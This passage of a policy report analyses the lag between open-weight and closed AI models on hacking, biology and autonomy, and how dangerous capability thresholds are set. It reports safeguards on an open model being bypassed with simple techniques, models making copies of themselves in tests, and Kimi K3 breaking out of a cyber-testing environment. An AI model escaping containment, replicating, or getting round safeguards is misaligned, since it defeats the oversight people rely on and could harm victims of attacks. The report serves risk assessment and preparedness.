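Other open models in Raschka's data were further behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days in January 2025 and Kimi K3 by 95 days in July 2026. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026. American open models therefore trail Chinese ones by about three months.

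This method can measure a lag only after an open model has caught up. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's scale and K3.1 Pro scored 337. No open model had reached 368, so nobody can yet measure the lag at that level. A government that wants to predict when models as capable as today's frontier will be downloadable has to assume that the next lag will be similar to the last one.

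A small error in a score can also move the lag by months. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so the lag was at least five months. But the error range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If K2.6's true score is at the bottom of that range, GPT-5 had already matched it in August 2025, more than eight months earlier. If it is at the top, K2.6 was level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later. This comparison probably overstates the uncertainty in the lag, because some of the error likely moves every model's score in the same direction.

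### General ability

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. Its May 2026 estimate, given at the start of this report, was four months and 8 points. The point figures are not comparable because the scale changed. For example, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were four to six points apart in the October data but less than three apart in the May data. The one-month difference between the average lags is also too small to show a trend.

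A comparison of 17 benchmarks found longer lags. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of threshold scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones the following January, a lag of 4.3 months on each. About 110 measurements gave a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions are not freely available.

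Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. The estimate comes from trends fitted to METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In this fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. When the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, the best open one has a horizon of about seven hours.

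It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that it halves with each generation of AI. The study used a different set of tests for each generation and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model. For models that reason at length before answering, it took 8.5 months. For agents, Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, which is close to half. But GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, so by that comparison the lag fell by less than a third.

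In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, however, open-weight models lagged least around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and the lag has grown since.

Dborin (2026), founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed in *Prediction* how much a trend depends on the choice of test. On one general index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 measures from the same source, however, the average lag had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days, using a related index.

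A roughly constant lag of a few months fits the evidence better than a lag that is about to vanish. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months. By a similar extrapolation, they would overtake closed models in about 11 months if both trends continued. But, as in Gan's model, followers have less left to copy as they catch up.

### Hacking

The most detailed measurements concern cyberattacks. In its July 2026 study, AISI compared two open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

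The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them. Another 25 suited someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suited someone with three to ten years, and eight called for more than ten years. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

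In the second part, agents attempted the 32-step attack described earlier on a simulated corporate network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models with similar results on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the network attack | As far as Claude Opus 4.5 | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
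| Lag on the network attack | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
| Cost of one full attack run | $46 | $1.19 |

The same attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On narrow tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost $12.50 and $0.28. These costs are based on advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so a user's costs may differ.

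AISI concluded from GLM-5.2's results that the best open models trail the frontier by four to seven months on hacking. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI trusts the result from simulated networks less than the one from narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. In the network testing, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It is unclear from the results whether it lacked a hacking skill or failed to keep track of a long task.

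AISI also warned that its July result could not predict how soon open models would match the newest closed ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

The next open model tested, Kimi K3, was still well below that new level. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined it in July, days before its weights were due to be released. On average, it reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

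The difference was greater on ExploitBench, a test built at Carnegie Mellon University from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models have to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the top American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

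UK AISI and CAISI called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their overall hacking score for the model comes from ExploitBench alone. They also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. They did not report how many months Kimi K3 trails the frontier. A model can score far below the frontier but trail it by only a short time if the frontier has just jumped, and here the jump was only three months old.

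Open models soon closed much of that gap. Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Epoch AI scores hacking ability with an index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds attacks on known flaws. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). In mid-October, Barry therefore put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

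At GLM-5.3's release two months earlier, the same comparison would have given four or five months, so Epoch AI's figure is consistent with AISI's, which measures the time between the two models' releases. Anthropic security researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure by a looser comparison, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived within five months of its announcement. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had raised the frontier to 171 on Epoch AI's index. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

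In December AISI reported that the lag had "broadly held". It had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, was level with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, five months earlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Tests | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General index, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General index, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
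| General index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 2 months at release, 3 months a few weeks later |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are. Test questions can end up in training data, and Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. Open models' lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions are harder to train on or imitate. All developers are tempted to train for public tests, but the leading closed laboratories have more paying customers to learn from and may depend less on test scores to attract attention.

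Experience with real work supports this. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open models struggled even with those.

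The lag also depends on the kind of task. AISI found a longer lag on the 32-step network attack than on narrow tasks, and the network attack is closer to what a real attacker would attempt. Open models trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* test of visual reasoning, which uses questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In Mozilla's figures, Kimi K3 was within a point of the leading closed model at working from a command line. But DeepSeek V4-Pro found only 41% of the facts hidden in a very long text, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%. An average over many abilities is therefore a poor guide to the lag in the one that a particular attacker needs.

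Other flaws in the measurements make open models look worse than they are. Testers get more out of a model when they search for the instructions, tools and settings that bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private test questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can weaken a model without anyone noticing. Closed models may also pass a threshold first by luck, because testers try more of them. An attacker who tunes an open model for one purpose might therefore be closer to the frontier than the tests suggest.

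### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these estimates measure the lag from the date when the public, or at least some customers, could first use a closed model. The true lag also includes the time the laboratory had the finished model before releasing it.

The delay between finishing a closed model and releasing it can be as long as the measured lag. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. If a developer releases a closed model almost four months after finishing it, and an open model matches it four months later, the true lag is nearly eight months.

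Limited releases also make it harder to decide when the lag begins. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026. Epoch AI counts it from that month, while Raschka counts only models the public can use. If the policy is to prepare during the lag, the lag should be measured from when defenders get access. The months a finished model spends inside a laboratory help defenders only if the laboratory shares the model or at least warns them about it.

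Adding four months to the published estimates gives a true lag of roughly 7 to 14 months. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues observed that others caught up within one to two years. That was reasonable at the time, but only the top of the current range reaches one year, and a plan that still counts on two years of preparation would now have about 14 months at most.

### What an ordinary person can run

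The measured lags apply to the best open model, and few people own a computer that can run it. Moonshot describes its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has about three trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.5 terabytes.

In the summer of 2026, Mozilla compared the best open models that fit on different kinds of hardware. On a general index, the best open model of any size was three points behind the closed leader. The best that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip was 23 points behind. The lag of up to a year mentioned earlier for models that run on a gaming card dates from August 2025, when the best open models trailed by about three months.

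People who cannot buy the hardware can still rent it. At AISI's prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost $46 with the best open model of June 2026 and little more than a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company may notice such an attack and cut the user off, but a user who rents bare machines and installs the weights is harder to watch. The longer lag of models that run on home hardware therefore protects mainly against people who cannot afford to rent a server or fear leaving a trace.

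## Have open-weight models reached dangerous capability thresholds?

Whether a lag of four to seven months is a problem depends on what open-weight models can do when they are released. Open-weight models have matched the hacking ability of closed models that OpenAI considered dangerous enough to need special safeguards. They have probably done the same in biology, but the evidence is much weaker. Small open models can already copy themselves onto weakly defended test machines, but a model would need several other abilities to survive outside human control.

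### How developers define a dangerous level

A dangerous capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer judges that a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two thresholds. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI will not release one without strong safeguards. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

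In biology and chemistry, a High model can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat. A Critical one can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work itself when connected to laboratory equipment. In hacking, a High model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or can automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI calls a model Critical in hacking if it meets either of two conditions:

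- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19.

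Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company reasons that hacking alone would not be catastrophic enough. He finds it odd to leave hacking out "even now".

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes the company can foresee. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some areas to identify less extreme risks sooner.

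Most of these thresholds stay fixed as frontier models improve. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. For new weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that crosses either threshold in 2026 will therefore still be over it in 2030. Hacking is a partial exception, because the standard for a "reasonably hardened" target rises as defences improve.

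### How testers decide

A developer first works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model and which abilities that would take. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) then recommends choosing tasks that stand in for those abilities and deciding what score would make misuse plausible. A model that scores below that score needs no special safeguards. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold for each critical capability level, which should warn it if a model might reach that level before its next full assessment.

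The tests range from automatic question sets to trials with people. Anthropic used automatic tests on Claude Mythos Preview, asked experts to probe its knowledge of biology, and ran two uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it.

Low scores on these tests are more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer virology questions will not be much help to a novice, but one that answers them all may still give poor advice when an experiment goes wrong. As the automatic tests become too easy for models, developers rely more on expert judgement. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's case for placing it below CB-2 depended mostly on people probing the model, which had failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

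Outsiders have less information about the risks of open models than of closed ones. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web. Even full testing would leave the size of the danger unclear. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of biological and similar harms highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

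### When closed models reached these levels

Developers usually start treating a model as dangerous when they can no longer rule out that it is. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first model with High capability in biology in July 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex as its first with High capability in hacking in February 2026. Both times, it said it was taking precautions and lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it switched on stronger protections against biological misuse. The news site gentic.news notes that Anthropic was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold.

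| Level | First closed model treated as having reached it |
|---|---|
| Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 (as a precaution); ChatGPT agent, July 2025 (as a precaution) |
| Replacing top specialists in making new ones (Anthropic's CB-2) | Not reached by Claude Mythos 5 or 5.1, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Hacking, High (OpenAI) | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 (as a precaution) |
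| Hacking, Critical (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The evidence that models have reached the first biological level, CB-1, has become stronger. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's assessment, describes CB-1 as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model in June. It judged the model to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

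OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its next model. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. No Google model up to Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google's own critical level for hacking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only the alert threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

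Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as reached if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing in November 2026 it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models.

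### Hacking

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers and tested the closed models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off.

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
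|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scored almost as high as the closed models on science questions but only about half as high as the best of them on hacking and programming. A high general score is therefore weak evidence that an open model has reached a particular dangerous capability threshold.

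ExploitBench covers only part of what OpenAI's thresholds require. It gives the model vulnerable software and the patch that fixes the flaw, so the model does not have to find the flaw itself. A model could therefore score 100% without ever discovering an unknown flaw, which one of the conditions for the Critical threshold includes as a requirement.

Kimi K3 brought open models closer to the threshold in July 2026, when it completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. This falls short of OpenAI's High level, which refers to reasonably hardened targets. The simulated network had no defenders or security tools, and the model was not penalized for triggering alerts. The network's designers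 had also built in a route to the end of the attack, which a real network may not have.

In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, although that index mostly tests attacks on known flaws.

The strongest result so far comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December 2026 AISI reported that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to reach this level, though neither model completed the hardest network. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training. The model might have performed better if that material had been included.

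Open models have therefore very probably reached the level OpenAI treats as High. AISI had found that, on tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High. K3.1 Pro now matches a much stronger model on whole attacks. But none of these results shows that an open model has reached Critical. Mythos 5 came out three months before GPT-6 Astra and could not complete AISI's hardest network, let alone break into many well-defended real systems.

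GLM-5.2's safeguards worked only against obvious misuse. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals trained away.

Poorly protected open models can weaken the case for safeguards on closed ones. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can already do. The company reasons in its framework that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That is sensible for each company separately, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. Anthropic gives a similar reason for no longer promising to keep the risk from its own models low regardless of what its competitors do.

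High scores on hacking tests do not always lead to disaster, but the example sceptics give is a closed model. Epoch AI reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. OpenAI could watch GPT-5.5's users and block them, so the launch is weak evidence of what happens when anyone can run a similar model without supervision. Attackers have since begun using open models.

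### Biology

Before publishing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands by training it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the High level in both areas. The method is still good because it measures what a determined attacker could get out of the weights, but the result is more than a year old, and open models have improved a great deal since.

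The most direct evidence on newer open models comes from the safety nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both good and harmful ends. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came out in spring 2026, nearly a year after Anthropic and OpenAI first took precautions against biological misuse. If GLM-5.2 trailed those two models by a few months, it was probably more capable than the models that had prompted the precautions.

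In CAISI's biology tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these results don't show whether GLM-5.2 has reached a dangerous capability threshold. A model could look dangerous on this test by confidently giving useless advice.

Even when a model answers correctly, a novice may not be able to carry out the procedure. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested this with 153 novices (Hong et al., *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. All attempted laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses.

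| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled results suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

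The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, although some of those models had already prompted precautions or were close to doing so. It also shows that turning a good answer into a finished product can still take a lot of practical skill. But so few people in either group finished the whole series that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion, the most worrying outcome. Closed models have improved since then and, judging by the measured lags, open models overtook the trial's models during 2026.

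K3.1 Pro is now the most important open model. It matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index of general ability. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 with special biological safeguards because it was not certain that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons. K3.1 Pro may not know as much biology, but people who download it can run it without any safeguards.

### Autonomy

Developers now give self-replication less weight as a threshold in its own right. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024 it turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing, because it no longer thought the original level justified those safeguards. OpenAI lists autonomous replication as a research topic and tracks it less closely than biology or hacking.

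Open models passed the simplest self-replication test early. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open models had made working copies of themselves, Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in 90%. But the weights were already on the machine, so the models mostly had to copy their own files and run the copy. Air and colleagues set a harder test, described above, in which small open models first had to break into another machine.

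OpenAI's definition requires much more than copying. The model must also resist being shut down, get enough resources to maintain and expand its operations, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. The replication tests leave most of this out. A test that lasts a few hours cannot show whether an agent could keep finding chips to run on in real life, possibly for months, while companies and police looked for its copies.

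Size also makes it harder for the most capable open models to replicate. Each copy of K3.1 Pro needs a powerful server, and moving its 1.5 terabytes of weights might attract attention. The smaller models in the replication tests are easier to copy, but they would be less dangerous if they replicated because they are worse at staying hidden and earning money.

Long tasks without supervision give a better idea of how an agent would cope on its own. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. CAISI's PortBench test, in which a model has to rewrite a whole command-line program in another language, shows a larger difference. GLM-5.2's programs passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, while those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview passed around 80%. CAISI keeps this test private, so developers cannot easily train for it. However, an agent outside human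 control would also face opponents trying to stop it, which PortBench does not test.

The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, as American models had done before it. The breakout shows that the environment was not secure enough to contain K3, but not that K3 could have kept itself running outside it.

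Anthropic's threshold for automated research is harder for a trailing model to reach because half of it, doubling the speed at which the frontier advances, is relative. A model that matches last year's frontier will not double the speed of today's, so controlling the frontier covers this half well. The other half, replacing a company's entire research staff, is closer to an absolute level. A trailing actor with a model that could do this could speed up its own progress, even if the leaders were further ahead.

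### Does the lag predict when open models arrive?

A government could try to predict when an open model will reach a dangerous level by adding the measured lag to the date when a closed model first reached it. AISI has measured two lags in hacking, six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. The table applies both lags to four milestones.

| Milestone | First closed model | Forecast with a lag of 6–10 months | Forecast with a lag of 4–7 months | First open model |
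|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level in hacking | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | August–December 2026 | June–September 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 (on narrow tasks) |
| Completing the 32-step network attack | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | October 2026–February 2027 | August–November 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (once in ten attempts) |
| Mythos 5's level on AISI's new networks | Mythos 5, June 2026 | December 2026–April 2027 | October 2026–January 2027 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
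| OpenAI's Critical level in hacking | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | March–July 2027 | January–April 2027 | Not yet shown |

The dates predicted from the older lag were all too late. A planner who relied on it in early 2026 would have expected the first High open model in August at the earliest, but it came in June. The newer lag is more accurate, but the first row is not a fair test of it because AISI calculated the four-month figure by comparing GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6. Only the third row is a clear success, which is not much evidence for the newer lag.

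The second row depends heavily on what counts as arriving. No model had completed the network attack before Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. Kimi K3's single success is not far below that, and chance could explain the difference. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

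But Mythos Preview kept improving. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts and a second network, called Cooling Tower, in three of ten. Kimi K3 was the first open model to complete the full attack, but it could not do so reliably. The first success matters most to a cautious government because an attacker can keep trying. Against a real company, though, each failed attempt may alert the defenders.

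Dangerous abilities might also spread more slowly than general ones. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 lagged far behind in building attacks because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that distilled Claude would collect few examples of that skill. If so, blocking dangerous answers delays other developers as well as ordinary users, and the same might be true of biology. But K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within five months of Mythos 5's release, which suggests that any such delay in hacking is short.

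The newer lag suggests that an open model will reach Critical hacking ability between January and April 2027. The forecast could be too early if GPT-6 Astra was an unusually large advance, or if Moonshot and its rivals remove more hacking material from training. It could be too late if the lag keeps shrinking, or if the first attackers to use such a model tune it for hacking better than testers do.

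## What happened when frontier hacking ability became downloadable?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and by September anyone could download a model that was nearly as good at hacking. Attacks rose steeply that autumn, though open-weight models were only one of several likely causes. None of the reported incidents killed large numbers of people or crippled a country's infrastructure.

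### From a restricted release to a download

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level and wanted defenders to find as many flaws as possible before they did.

The next two open models lacked frontier hacking ability. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI published on 16 June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February, according to CAISI (2026). In July, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models.

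Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Zhipu AI wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected". GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from later training. Zhipu AI had closed most of its gap with Mythos Preview in two months without pretraining a new model.

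The weights came out at the end of August under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI. The two weeks of work on safeguards achieved little. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, but anyone with the weights can repeat the test.

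Moonshot was more careful with Kimi K3.1 Pro and removed hacking material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Models | Attacks and warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to selected defenders | |
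| 16 June | GLM-5.2 weights | |
| End of August | GLM-5.3 weights | |
| September | | Start of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that British officials later report |
| 1–16 October | | 830 breach reports in Japan |
| 17 October | | First known attacks on a flaw in PHP |
| 21 October | | PHP fix |
| Late October | | Binance theft |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | |
| 5 December | | FBI warning about critical infrastructure |

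### What people expected in April

When Anthropic announced the restricted release, it wrote that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Mowshowitz wrote on 9 April that Mythos would give attackers unknown flaws in "essentially all the software on Earth", and that the result would be chaos.

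These statements are hard to test. Anthropic's "could be severe" is compatible with almost any outcome. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were writing about a model that defenders had only just begun to use, so their predictions apply most directly to a leak in April, almost five months before GLM-5.3 arrived.

In June, Epoch AI forecast that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. That month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026). More than 100 people signed an open letter about a "limited window" to prepare, and they thought hospitals were among the organisations that could soon be at risk (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of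 "limited window"*, 2026).

Many security specialists were calmer. In mid-September, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that experts thought organisations could largely control the threat with familiar security measures and policy choices.

### Black October

Five weeks later, much of the web was waiting for an emergency fix to PHP, the programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several groups of researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, to find critical flaws in PHP. An attacker could take over the computer running any site that had not installed the fix. The bug was 14 years old. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but it had not seemed important.

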